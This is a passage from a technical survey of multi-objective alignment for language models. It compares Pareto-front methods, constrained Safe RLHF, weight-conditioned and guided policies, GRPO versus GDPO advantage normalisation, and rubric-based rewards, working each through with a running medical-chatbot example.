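Training one policy for each of several weightings is the obvious way to trace the Pareto front, but it can miss some options because each policy maximises a weighted sum. Suppose three answers score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45) on accuracy and concision. All three are Pareto-optimal. If accuracy has weight $w$ and concision $1-w$, their weighted totals are $w$, $1-w$ and 0.45. Either $w$ or $1-w$ is always at least 0.5, so no weights select the balanced answer. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) lists alternatives, including the $\epsilon$-constraint method, which maximises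 one objective while keeping the others at or above set levels. If concision must be at least 0.4, this method selects the balanced answer because it is the more accurate of the two that qualify.

A language model can also randomise between the two extreme answers. If it gives each equally often, it averages (0.5, 0.5), which is higher than the balanced answer on both objectives. But every user gets either an accurate, long-winded answer or a concise, wrong one. A developer who wants each answer to be balanced could reward it by the lower of its two scores, which is 0 for both extremes and 0.45 for the balanced answer.

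In *SURF*, Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026) show that weighted sums of averages can reach the whole Pareto front when training includes the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. The result assumes that training finds the best policy for each weighting and that a policy can give any answer any probability, which a real network can only approximate. *A Tale of Two Problems* (2026) reports that weighted sums explored the front irregularly in a language-model task.

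Evenly spaced weights also don't give evenly spaced trade-offs. For a single prompt, the best policy is

$$\pi_w(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{w\,r_1(y) + (1-w)\,r_2(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. Suppose the starting model gives the three answers above equally often, and $\beta$ is 0.1. Raising $w$ from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the share of accurate answers from 38% to 74%, while raising it from 0.9 to 1 only moves that share from 98.9% to 99.6%. Jiang and colleagues therefore measure the distances between neighbouring points during training and shift the weights to even them out. On a summarisation task, this cut the relative variation in spacing from 0.65 to 0.30.

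### Averaging separately trained policies

Training a policy for every weighting is expensive. Rewarded soups need only one training run per objective:

1. Start from the same fine-tuned model and train a separate policy on each reward.
2. Average the policies' parameters, $\theta_\lambda = \sum_i \lambda_i \theta_i$, where the $\lambda_i$ are non-negative and add up to 1.
3. Try several values of $\lambda$ on sample prompts and keep the one that best suits the user.

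It is surprising that averaging parameters works, because the average of two networks with the same output can have a different output. For example, a network that multiplies two parameters outputs 1 whether they are set to 4 and 0.25 or to 0.25 and 4, but averaging the two settings gives 2.125 and 2.125, whose product is about 4.5. Rame and colleagues argue that fine-tuning from a shared starting point keeps the parameters close enough to average, though they have no general proof.

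They compared soups with separate runs by measuring the area between each front and an ideal point, where lower is better. With a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, soups scored 0.367 on news summaries and separate runs scored 0.340. On summaries of Reddit posts, soups scored 1.176 and separate runs scored 1.186. Soups made from two training runs therefore did about as well as many separate runs.

Later results are less favourable to soups. Jiang and colleagues compared methods by *hypervolume*, the area a front covers above a fixed reference point, where higher is better. On Reddit summaries with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, soups scored 0.75, evenly weighted separate runs 3.76, and their own method 4.03. They suggest that the small model and short training may have contributed to these results. Relying on a soup would be unwise without training at least one intermediate weighting directly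 for comparison.

### Preference optimisation with several objectives

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, extend Direct Preference Optimization to several objectives. Their method, MODPO, takes comparisons on one objective and uses reward models for the rest. With two objectives, the loss on each pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\Delta_\pi - (1-w)\,\Delta_r}{w}\right), \qquad \Delta_\pi = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}$$

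Here $w$ is the weight on the objective with comparisons, and $\Delta_r$ is the winner's score minus the loser's on the other objective. $\Delta_\pi$ measures how far training has shifted the policy towards the winner.

For example, suppose 75% of evaluators find one answer more helpful than another, but it scores 2 points lower on harmlessness. Ordinary preference optimisation on helpfulness settles at $\Delta_\pi = 1.10$. With equal weights, MODPO settles where $(\Delta_\pi + 1)/0.5 = 1.10$, so $\Delta_\pi = -0.45$, and the policy shifts towards the less helpful, safer answer. This value equals the weighted sum of the two differences, $0.5 \times 1.10 + 0.5 \times (-2)$, so in theory MODPO has the same optimum as reinforcement learning on the weighted sum.

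The method needs much less compute than reinforcement learning. Training each policy took 4.0 GPU hours instead of 13.8 on a safety task, and 9.4 instead of 34.0 on long-form question answering. On the safety task, scored by reward models rather than people, its Pareto front was at least as good as that of reinforcement learning, which did slightly better on harmlessness and slightly worse on helpfulness. But each new weighting of the objectives still requires another training run.

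### A limit in place of a weight

For some objectives, a limit is easier to justify than a weight. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, then trained a reward model $R$ on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model $C$ on the harmlessness judgements. A positive cost means the answer is harmful. Annotators also agreed more often when the questions were separate, 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% on a single overall preference.

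The policy maximises average reward while keeping average cost at or below a limit $d$. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) writes the combined objective as

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y) - \lambda\,(C(x,y) - d)\big]$$

The developer sets a limit on the average cost. Training then alternates between improving the policy and adjusting the weight $\lambda$, which rises when the average cost exceeds the limit and falls when the cost is below it.

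Dai and colleagues compared the adjustable weight with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. Models trained with high or low fixed weights did poorly on one objective, and even those trained with moderate weights did worse than the model trained with the adjustable weight. But if weighted sums can reach the whole Pareto front, some fixed weight should do equally well, so the main advantage of an adjustable weight may be that nobody has to search for the right value. After three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. The constraint was not the only cause, because each round also used new preference data and the later rounds added prompts from deliberate attacks.

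An average can hide serious failures. If 90% of answers have a cost of −1 and 10% have a cost of 5, the average is −0.4, which satisfies a limit of zero. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF also doesn't guarantee that the trained model meets its limit, and proposes a version with a probabilistic guarantee. The finished policy still has only one trade-off, so a stricter limit means training again.

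### Conditioning the policy on weights

A single policy can learn many trade-offs if the weights are part of its input. *One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) puts the weights at the start of the prompt, for instance 0.3 for humour and 0.7 for helpfulness. The method trains the policy on eleven weightings and uses the requested weights to combine the rewards. It also applies a penalty when the average rewards are too far from the weights. This penalty ties the rewards to the request, but it makes the method sensitive to how the rewards are scaled and pushes down any reward that is higher than its weight.

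The table gives the hypervolume of each method's front:

| Method | Humour and helpfulness | Harmlessness and helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in the prompt | 14.18 | 10.22 |
| Target rewards in the prompt, supervised training | 6.69 | 9.26 |
| Separate run for each weighting | 6.77 | 9.05 |
| Rewarded soups | 6.10 | 8.91 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the separate runs because they covered only five weightings. That probably can't explain the gap in the first column, but it might explain the gap in the second. The method ordered the trade-offs no better than the separate runs did, since both had a perfect rank correlation with the requested weights.

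The policy also handled weightings it hadn't trained on without obvious loss, though these were only intermediate values because training had included both extremes. *GraphAllocBench* (2026) tested weight-conditioned policies on resource allocation instead of language. It found that they can miss parts of the Pareto front when one reward is sparse or when training gets stuck in a local optimum.

### Guiding a frozen model

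The last approach leaves the main model unchanged and steers it as it writes. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *UniARM*, train a separate reward model that takes the desired weights as input and scores each possible next token. The system then chooses tokens with probability

$$p(y_t) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y_t)\;\pi_\theta(y_t \mid \alpha)^{1/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the frozen model, $\pi_\theta$ the reward model and $\alpha$ the weights. Both also depend on the prompt and the text so far. Suppose the frozen model gives "rest" a probability of 0.6 and "call" 0.4, while the reward model, with a high weight on safety, gives 0.2 and 0.8. With $\beta = 1$, the products are 0.12 and 0.32, so the probability of "call" rises to 73%.

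On a safety task with a 7-billion-parameter model, this produced a hypervolume of 129.2, compared with 109.0 for the best earlier guidance method and 68.5 for rewarded soups. The same small reward model could also guide a 65-billion-parameter model without retraining the larger model. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) similarly sets the trade-off between reward and cost during generation instead of training.

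Guidance increases the compute needed for every answer, because the reward model has to run alongside the main model. With three objectives, an older method that used a separate reward model for each took 18.6 seconds to generate 128 tokens, while Xie and colleagues' method took 8.7 seconds with a single reward model.

### Choosing a method

| Method | Training | To change the trade-off | At use |
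|---|---|---|---|
| Separate runs | One policy per weighting | Train again | One policy |
| Rewarded soups | One policy per objective | Average the parameters again | One policy |
| MODPO | Reward models for all but one objective, then one policy per weighting | Train again, at lower cost | One policy |
| Safe RLHF | A reward model, a cost model and one policy | Train again with a new limit | One policy |
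| Weights in the prompt | Reward models and one policy | Change the prompt | One policy |
| Guided generation | One small reward model | Change its input | Frozen model and reward model |

Putting the weights in the prompt looks like the best choice for a product with a slider, since changing them takes almost no extra compute. Guidance makes more sense when the main model is too large to retrain. A developer who needs only two or three versions can train each one. Users probably shouldn't be able to trade away accuracy or safety for brevity, so those objectives may need limits even if the others have sliders.

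Some products can't ask users for weights. Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, instead train one policy to perform well even when users' preferences differ from those in the training data. Users can't adjust the policy, but they don't need to know which weights they want.

### Reading a front

Comparing single points from two methods is misleading, because one may give better concise answers and the other better detailed ones. The method whose curve lies above the other's everywhere is better, but if the curves cross, the choice depends on which trade-offs people will use.

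Hypervolume summarises a curve in one number, but it depends on the reference point, the reward scale and the number of points tested. With a reference point of (0, 0), a front with points at (1, 0.2) and (0.2, 1) has a hypervolume of 0.36. Adding a point at (0.6, 0.6) raises it to 0.52, even if the method could already reach that point. Methods should therefore be tested with the same number of weightings, and hypervolumes from different papers aren't comparable. Evenly spaced points can still fall short of the front. Jiang and colleagues found this with soups, which had the most even spacing in a game that trades treasure against travel time.

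Evaluations should also check that changing each weight changes the attribute it names. Xie and colleagues multiply the requested weights by the rewards achieved and average the totals, which gives 3.58 for their method. But a policy that ignored the weights and always scored 4 on both objectives would get 4. Plotting each attribute against its own weight is a better test. The attribute scores should come from people or from a model that wasn't used in training, whereas the fronts described here rely mostly on reward models.

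Finally, changing one weight can alter attributes that aren't on the plot. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, measure this by splitting a change into requested and unrequested parts. Suppose a user wants a text to be 0.4 more formal and no harder to read, but the rewrite is 0.3 more formal and 0.4 harder. The rewrite makes only three quarters of the requested change in formality. The total change has length 0.5 and the unrequested part has length 0.4, so the side-effect score is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. When they asked models to rewrite texts, even Llama 3.3 70B had a median side-effect score of 0.718. Using reinforcement learning to reduce the distance from the request made a smaller model more accurate, but side effects remained.

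These models followed written instructions and weren't trained on adjustable weights, so the figures don't carry over directly, but the same measurement can be used. For the medical chatbot, a developer could raise the weight on concision in steps and check at each step whether the urgent-care advice is still there. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) covers a broader range of side effects, comparing language quality, general abilities and safety before and after steering. A two-objective front would show a loss in one of these only if it were one of the two objectives.

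## Turning scores into policy updates

GRPO updates the policy using only the differences in score between rollouts for the same prompt, however the developer weights the objectives. In the medical example, none of the rollouts A, B, C and D mentions urgent care, so their advantages would stay the same even if the developer made that criterion count ten times as much as any other.

### When rollouts don't differ

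The chance that a yes/no criterion drops out of an update depends on how often the policy meets it. If the policy meets it with probability $p$, independently in each of $G$ rollouts, the criterion is inactive with probability

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

With eight rollouts, this probability is below 1% when $p$ is 0.5, 43% when $p$ is 0.9 or 0.1, and 92% when $p$ is 0.99 or 0.01. Most updates are therefore unaffected by what the policy nearly always or almost never does, and the urgent-care advice may be something it almost never gives.

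*Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) examines advantage collapse, in which all the rewards in a group tie. Rewards can tie because the rollouts have the same profile or because different profiles have the same total.

Detailed feedback makes complete ties less common. *ARBOR* (2026), which trains agents that search for information, compared a reward based on the final answer with one that added rubric scores. The rubric scores created differences in 32–42% of the groups that had tied. They helped most where every rollout had failed, because a promising search can still score higher on a rubric than a poor one.

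But rubrics don't eliminate ties. Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model in fixed-length phases that alternated between answering prompts and writing rubrics for them. On 100 fixed prompts, 27% to 32% of groups tied completely at each check up to step 800, and 44% did at step 1,000.

### Normalising each reward before adding

Some information disappears even when the totals differ. In *GDPO* (January 2026), Liu, Dong and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, illustrated this with two rollouts and two yes/no rewards. GDPO is short for Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization, the name of their method.

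| First rollout | Second rollout | Totals | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meets neither | Meets one | 0, 1 | −0.707, +0.707 | −0.707, +0.707 |
| Meets neither | Meets both | 0, 2 | −0.707, +0.707 | −1.414, +1.414 |
| Meets only the first | Meets only the second | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

(These figures use a standard deviation that divides by the number of rollouts minus one. Dividing by the number of rollouts, as the medical example does, gives 1 and 2 in place of 0.707 and 1.414.)

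A rollout that does better on both rewards gets no more reinforcement from GRPO than one that does better on only one. In *CorrGRPO*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the standard deviation in GRPO's denominator. The variance of a total includes the covariances between its parts, so the standard deviation grows when two rewards rise together. In the second row, the standard deviation and the difference between the totals both double, so their ratio stays the same.

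GDPO normalises each reward within the group first, then adds the results:

$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{i,k} - \operatorname{mean}(r_{1,k},\dots,r_{G,k})}{\operatorname{std}(r_{1,k},\dots,r_{G,k})}$$

Here $r_{i,k}$ is reward $k$ of rollout $i$ and $w_k$ is its weight. A reward that is the same for every rollout in the group adds nothing to the sum. GDPO then normalises the sums again over the whole training batch, which covers many prompts, so a rollout that wins on both rewards keeps its larger advantage. Without this step, training occasionally failed to converge. *MO-GRPO* (2025) had already used each reward's variance to even out the rewards' influence.

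### Profiles that still cancel

For yes/no criteria, it is easy to work out what GDPO changes. If a share $p$ of the group meets a criterion, its standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so meeting the criterion instead of missing it adds

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

to a rollout's sum. GDPO is therefore still a weighted sum of verdicts, but the weights depend on how the group performed. With equal $w_k$, a criterion that half the rollouts meet has a weight of 2. One on which a single rollout out of eight differs from the rest has a weight of 3.02.

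In the medical example, half the rollouts are correct and half are concise, so both criteria have the same weight. A gains 1 for being correct and loses 1 for being long-winded, while B gains 1 for being concise and loses 1 for being wrong, so both still end up at zero. C gets +2 and D gets −2. *BalCapRL* (2026), which applies separate normalisation to image captioning, proves that equal totals do not generally lead to equal advantages under this approach, although they do for A and B.

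Liu and colleagues use an example with three rollouts to show the benefit of GDPO. Two rollouts meet only the first reward and the third meets only the second. All the totals are 1, so GRPO gives every rollout an advantage of zero. The normalised values are 0.71, 0.71 and −1.41 for the first reward, and −0.71, −0.71 and 1.41 for the second. With equal weights, these values add up to zero for every rollout, although Liu and colleagues write that GDPO would produce nonzero advantages here.

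The same thing happens whenever every rollout earns exactly one of two yes/no rewards, because the second reward is then always the opposite of the first. Unequal weights would separate the rollouts, but they would also break the tie in GRPO's ordinary total.

With three criteria, GDPO can separate a tied group. Suppose that two rollouts are correct and meet no other criterion, a third is only concise, and a fourth only says when to seek urgent care. The sums are

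$$\begin{aligned} \text{correct only:}\quad & 1 - 0.577 - 0.577 \approx -0.155\\ \text{concise only, or urgent care only:}\quad & -1 + 1.732 - 0.577 \approx +0.155 \end{aligned}$$

The update would make the two correct answers less likely, only because correctness was more common in this group than the other two qualities. The effect is small next to the +2 and −2 for C and D, but its direction is unrelated to what matters to a patient.

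Giving rare verdicts extra weight can help when the verdict reflects a rare success, but a rare verdict can also be a judge's mistake. If all eight rollouts meet a criterion and the judge wrongly fails one, GDPO gives that error about 1.5 times as much weight as a real difference on a criterion that half of the rollouts meet.

*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) makes the broader objection that GDPO still combines the rewards before the policy update, so conflicting preferences can interfere with one another as they do in GRPO.

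### Results with GDPO

Liu and colleagues first trained small Qwen2.5 models to call external tools. A format reward was 0 or 1, and a correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3. The table gives averages over five runs for the 1.5-billion-parameter model:

| Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without division by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
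| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

When the division by the standard deviation was left out, the model never learned the format, even though this simpler change would give the first two cases in the two-rollout example different values (±0.5 and ±1). GDPO also helped a 3-billion-parameter model, though by less (40.9% accuracy against 39.2% for GRPO).

GDPO's advantage here may come from putting the two rewards on the same scale and have little to do with ties. Correctness has a range of six points and format only one, so correctness can dominate a plain total. Running GRPO with correctness rescaled to between 0 and 1 would show how much of the gain comes from the change of scale alone.

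In the mathematics experiments, one reward was for a correct answer and the other for staying within 4,000 tokens. Accuracy in the table is the plain average across the five benchmarks that Liu and colleagues report. The last column gives the share of AIME answers over the token limit; AIME is the hardest of the five.

| Model | Accuracy before | GRPO | GDPO | Over the limit on AIME: before / GRPO / GDPO |
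|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 51.7% | 51.8% | 55.0% | 91.5% / 10.8% / 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 68.0% | 68.3% | 68.9% | 85.6% / 2.1% / 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 71.8% | 70.6% | 70.9% | 71.3% / 2.5% / 0.1% |

GDPO's accuracy gain over GRPO is clear only for the smallest model. On AIME itself, both methods made all three models less accurate in exchange for shorter answers. GDPO's most consistent advantage was in keeping to the length limit, which its heavier weighting of rare verdicts would explain. If just one of 16 rollouts exceeds the limit, GDPO gives length a weight of 4.13, about twice the weight it gives correctness when half the answers are right.

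For coding, Liu and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model to pass tests within a length limit. GDPO's test pass rate was 2.5 points higher than GRPO's on average over four benchmarks, and the two methods exceeded the limit about equally often. After they added a third reward for code that runs without errors, the two methods had the same pass rate, but GDPO's share of answers over the limit was 3.4 points lower and its share of programs with bugs was 1.4 points lower.

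An independent comparison is less favourable. Hu and colleagues trained four sizes of a Qwen coding model on seven rewards:

| Model size | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 26.0% | 26.0% | 28.1% |
| 1.5 billion | 35.6% | 35.4% | 36.4% |
| 3 billion | 43.3% | 43.4% | 45.6% |
| 7 billion | 47.3% | 48.9% | 51.5% |

GDPO matched GRPO at three sizes and beat it by 1.6 points at the largest, which is roughly the sampling error on test sets of a few hundred problems. CorrGRPO, the paper's own method, did best throughout. It keeps GRPO's numerator and replaces the covariances in the denominator with correlations. In the two-rollout example, it assigns advantages of ±0.5 for both the single win and the double win, so it doesn't restore the distinction that motivated GDPO. Since CorrGRPO still did best, it is doubtful that the number of distinct advantages explains which method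 works better.

*Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* adapts GDPO to rubrics. With ordinary GRPO on chat prompts, the total rubric score kept rising while scores on the conciseness criteria steadily fell. The method sorts criteria into broad dimensions, normalises each dimension's scores within the group of sampled responses, and averages the dimensions equally. Late in training, the resulting policy scored 72.5 on Arena-Hard, compared with 67.4 for one trained on the plain rubric total. On HealthBench it scored 55.7, compared with 53.8 when training on the total and 55.5 when dropping a random 30% of the criteria from each reward.

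The total rubric score rose about equally fast with and without the method, so the gain came from which criteria the policy met. However, this version normalises the averages a second time within each group instead of over the batch. That makes single and double wins identical again, and if each criterion were its own dimension, it would raise the ±0.155 in the tied example to ±1.

### When one reward is much easier to earn

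In the mathematics experiments, the policy reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 steps, while its correctness fell. A developer who cares more about correctness would lower the weight on length. Liu and colleagues tried this with the 7-billion-parameter model, keeping the weight on correctness at 1. Reducing the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of AIME answers over the length limit by at most 1.3 percentage points, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect.

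One possible reason is how GRPO calculates advantages. If all the rollouts get a problem wrong, their total scores differ only because of length. Lowering the weight on length shrinks those differences and the standard deviation GRPO divides them by equally, so the advantages don't change and short wrong answers are favored over long ones as strongly as before.

A *conditional reward* avoids this by granting the easier reward only when the rollout has earned the harder one. Liu and colleagues gave credit for length only to correct answers:

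| Reward for length | GRPO: AIME accuracy | Over the limit | GDPO: AIME accuracy | Over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 50.2% | 2.1% | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With GDPO, accuracy rose above the starting model's 55.4%. Across the five benchmarks, the conditional reward raised average accuracy from 68.9% to 70.3% with GDPO but left it at 68.3% with GRPO. Changing the weight also had a steadier effect once the length reward depended on correctness.

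In the medical example, giving credit for concision only to correct answers would separate A from B. Under GRPO, A's advantage becomes +0.30 and B's becomes −0.90, while C gets +1.51 and D gets −0.90. B and D now have the same advantage, so the policy learns nothing about concision from wrong answers. This is reasonable if correctness comes first, but a policy that is rarely correct would learn little about being concise.

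Developers can't always guess which reward will be easier. In a tool-calling experiment with ordinary GRPO, *SAW* (2026) found that the correctness reward levelled off quickly while the format reward was still changing. Plotting each reward separately in a pilot run is a better guide than intuition.

### How many criteria are inactive

GDPO can't help with a criterion on which all rollouts agree, and there are many of these. *RuACT* (2026) counted them while training Qwen3-4B with GRPO on medical questions from Gunjal and colleagues' dataset, using eight rollouts per question. An observation was one criterion checked on one group:

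| State of the criterion | Share of 122,768 observations |
|---|---|
| No rollout met it (unreachable) | 25.19% |
| Some rollouts met it | 39.12% |
| Every rollout met it (saturated) | 35.69% |

About 61% of the criteria therefore had no effect on the update. The share of information lost may be different, because the count ignores the criteria's weights and a criterion that every answer meets may leave little to learn. Three quarters of the groups contained both unreachable and saturated criteria.

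A criterion counts as "unreachable" if none of eight sampled answers meets it, so further sampling could still produce a success. However, drawing 64 new answers did so for only 21% of the initially unreachable criteria. The model could meet such criteria, but almost never did unless the prompt stated them. On 100 of them, stating the criterion in the prompt raised the share of answers that met it from 1.13% to 91.25%, compared with 3.38% for generic instructions.

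Reweighting the criteria can't solve this. In *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, Tyagi, Guo and colleagues at Scale AI (2026) distinguish how important people consider a criterion from how useful it currently is for training. Their method keeps the human weights for evaluation but shifts the training signal toward criteria from which the policy can learn. This makes better use of the criteria whose scores vary, but does nothing for the inactive ones.

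### Teaching missing behaviour and splitting satisfied criteria

*RuACT* treats the two kinds of inactive criterion differently. For unreachable ones, it proceeds as follows:

1. Add up to three of the most heavily weighted unreachable criteria to the prompt, and have a frozen copy of the policy write an answer.
2. Continue only if that answer's total reward beats every ordinary rollout's.
3. Take the best ordinary rollout and compute the probabilities that the frozen copy, with the criteria in its prompt, gives to each next token.
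4. Train the policy to match those probabilities without the criteria in its prompt.

The check in the second step rejected 55% of the guided answers, usually because they improved on the missing criterion but got worse elsewhere, or weren't better overall. *ARISE* (Feng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to agents. When rollouts rarely meet a criterion, it adds written guidance about that criterion to the prompt for later rollouts, then removes the guidance as the success rate rises.

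For a saturated criterion, *RuACT* has a language model write narrower "child" criteria, and keeps up to three that some rollouts meet and others miss. The original criterion $j$ and its $m$ children share its weight:

$$\frac{w_j}{Z}\left[(1-\lambda)\,e_{ij} + \frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} e_{ijk}\right]$$

where $Z$ is the total weight of the rubric's positive criteria, $e_{ij}$ is rollout $i$'s verdict on the original criterion and $e_{ijk}$ its verdict on child $k$. The researchers set $\lambda$ to 0.5. In the medical example, "states the main recommendation" could split into "states it in the first two sentences" and "explains how to follow it". If A meets both and B meets neither, A's reward stays at 0.50 and B's falls to 0.375, which breaks their tie.

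A difference in reward is useful only if it reflects quality. Splitting criteria raised the share of answer pairs with different rewards from 66% to 89%, and agreement with an independent judge's ranking from 57.7% to 60.8%. When the researchers shuffled the child criteria, 90% of pairs had different rewards, but agreement fell to 53.6%. Judging GDPO by how many distinct advantages it produces may also be misleading for this reason.

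Averages over four medical and scientific benchmarks show that both parts helped:

| Training of Qwen3-4B | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 52.8% |
| GRPO | 56.5% |
| Reweighting the criteria | 57.3% |
| Teaching unreachable criteria only | 57.6% |
| Splitting saturated criteria only | 57.3% |
| Both | 59.1% |

Of 931 criteria that were unreachable at the start, the policy trained with both parts met 42.9% in at least one of eight unprompted answers. The policy trained with GRPO met 35.0%, so many became reachable without special treatment, presumably because the policy learned the same behaviour from other prompts.

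A much simpler remedy, discarding groups whose totals all tie, as in the DAPO method, did nearly as well on the medical benchmarks. It raised GRPO's average from 45.6% to 47.8%, compared with 48.2% for *RuACT*. Developers should probably try the simpler remedy first, because *RuACT* needs extra model calls for guidance, child criteria and judging. Language-model judges produced all these scores, and the tests cover only models of up to 4 billion parameters.

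### Replacing satisfied criteria

*RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) goes further and replaces saturated criteria. When all eight rollouts get full marks on a criterion, a language model compares the answers and writes a new criterion that targets a remaining difference. The judge then rescores the same eight answers before the update. Each update replaces at most three criteria. Criteria with uniformly low scores stay, because they may describe something the policy still needs to learn.

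The main task was writing video scripts. In one case, all eight scripts included every element the user had asked for. The replacement criterion was whether the script explained its events. A script whose ending accounted for the earlier clues kept full marks, while one that called its ghost "a fear of failure" without explaining the supernatural events got zero.

The researchers compared several versions on a 4-billion-parameter model, which scored 63.7 out of 100 before training:

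| Rubric for each prompt | Average score |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 71.98 |
| Replacements reward a desired quality | 73.96 |
| Replacements of both kinds | 74.63 |
| Replacements penalise an observed flaw | 75.80 |

These are averages over four training runs. Human raters also preferred the best version's script in 38 of 60 pairs and the fixed rubric's in 13, and were undecided on the rest. The five raters were computer science students, so the result doesn't show what screenwriters would prefer. The gains over a fixed rubric were small on two general writing benchmarks: 8.34 against 8.26 out of 10 on one, and 4.26 against 4.15 out of 5 on the other.

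Replacement criteria that penalised flaws restored differences in score 78.2% of the time, but the effect did not always last. Of the new criteria that had lowered some scores and reappeared unchanged in the second pass through the data, 24.5% had become saturated.

Removing a saturated criterion has a drawback, even though the criterion contributes nothing to the current update. As long as "states the main recommendation" stays in the rubric, the first rollout to omit the recommendation loses reward, and the criterion affects training again. Once a developer removes it, the rubric may no longer discourage the omission. Tian and colleagues found that later scripts still met most of the earlier requirements, but for medical advice it would be safer to keep the original criterion at reduced weight, as *RuACT* does.

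Chen and colleagues' method, RACE, also trains the model that writes the rubrics. When a group of answers gets nearly equal rewards, RACE checks whether the answers themselves are nearly the same. If they are, it leaves the group out of the policy update. If they differ, it treats the rubric as the cause and saves the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. When too many groups have high, nearly equal rewards, training switches to the rubric writer, which is rewarded for rubrics that widen the score gap between the saved answers.

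RACE averaged 73.0 on eight tests of mathematics, code, reasoning and knowledge, compared with 71.3 for the best fixed schedule. Including nearly tied groups in the policy updates lowered the average to 70.8. Much of the benefit therefore depends on leaving those groups out. Even with RACE, 24.5% of groups tied completely, mostly because all their answers scored high.

The rubric writer can also be rewarded for an arbitrary preference. When a group's rewards are exactly equal, a fixed rule decides which saved answer counts as better, and the writer earns reward for favouring that answer even though the old rubric didn't score it higher and no person judged it better. If a stronger judge or a human compared the two saved answers first, the new rubric would have a real difference to capture.

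## Directing feedback to the right part of an answer

GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. GDPO changes the size of that advantage but still applies it to the whole answer. The update therefore reinforces or suppresses all the passages in an answer together, even when some are good and others are bad.

Suppose that D, the wrong and long-winded answer in the medical example, were the only rollout with advice on when to seek urgent care. D, A and B would then each total 2, and C would still total 3. D's advantage would be −0.58, so the update would make its urgent-care advice less likely along with its errors. No other rollout contains the advice, so nothing would offset this.

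### Rewards for individual segments

The idea of rewarding parts of an answer separately goes back to Fine-Grained RLHF, a method that Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, tested on long answers to factual questions. Annotators marked three types of error in a model's answers:

- irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text, within part of a sentence
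- false or unverifiable claims, within a sentence
- missing information, across the whole answer

Annotators seldom agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but they agreed reasonably well on whether a given sentence contained one. The researchers therefore trained one reward model per error type and had each score whole segments. The models for irrelevance and factual errors give +1 to a clean segment and −1 to a faulty one, while the model for missing information scores the entire answer. The reward for token $t$ is

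$$r_t = \sum_k \sum_j \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)\, w_k R_k(x,y,j) \;-\; \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t)}$$

where $R_k(x,y,j)$ is the score that reward model $k$ gives to segment $j$, $T_j^k$ is the last token of that segment, and $w_k$ is the weight of the error type. The last term is the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. Training used PPO, which estimates each token's advantage from the rewards that come after it. A penalty for a false sentence therefore doesn't affect the sentences that follow.

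The researchers compared this with ordinary training on pairwise preferences from the same annotators, using T5-large, a small model. Both kinds of annotation took about six minutes per question. On 200 test questions, people found the fine-grained policy's answer more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%, with ties in the rest. The fine-grained policy also made fewer factual errors and strayed from the question less often. People preferred its answer overall in 30.5% of cases and the other policy's in 24.5%, a gap that could easily be due to chance with 200 questions.

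That experiment changed both what annotators recorded and where the rewards went, so it can't show which mattered. A second experiment, on reducing toxic language, comes much closer to isolating the effect of where the rewards went. One policy received a single reward based on the toxicity of its whole answer, while the other received a reward after each sentence, equal to how much that sentence had lowered the toxicity score. Apart from a constant, the sentence rewards add up to the whole-answer reward, so the two policies differed only in where in the answer they received it. The average toxicity of the worst of four answers fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with the single reward and to 0.081 with sentence rewards, which also produced more fluent text than the single reward did. The policy was GPT-2 large, its answers had at most 48 tokens, and the same detector supplied the rewards and scored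 toxicity in the evaluation.

Segment rewards can still conflict. When Wu and colleagues removed the reward model that penalised irrelevant text, the policy copied long stretches of its source passages and its answers grew 76% longer.

Training a separate reward model for each error type is practical only when the same few errors recur across the dataset. A rubric criterion such as "says when to seek urgent care" may apply to only one prompt, which is too little data to train a reward model.

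### Splitting the advantage by criterion

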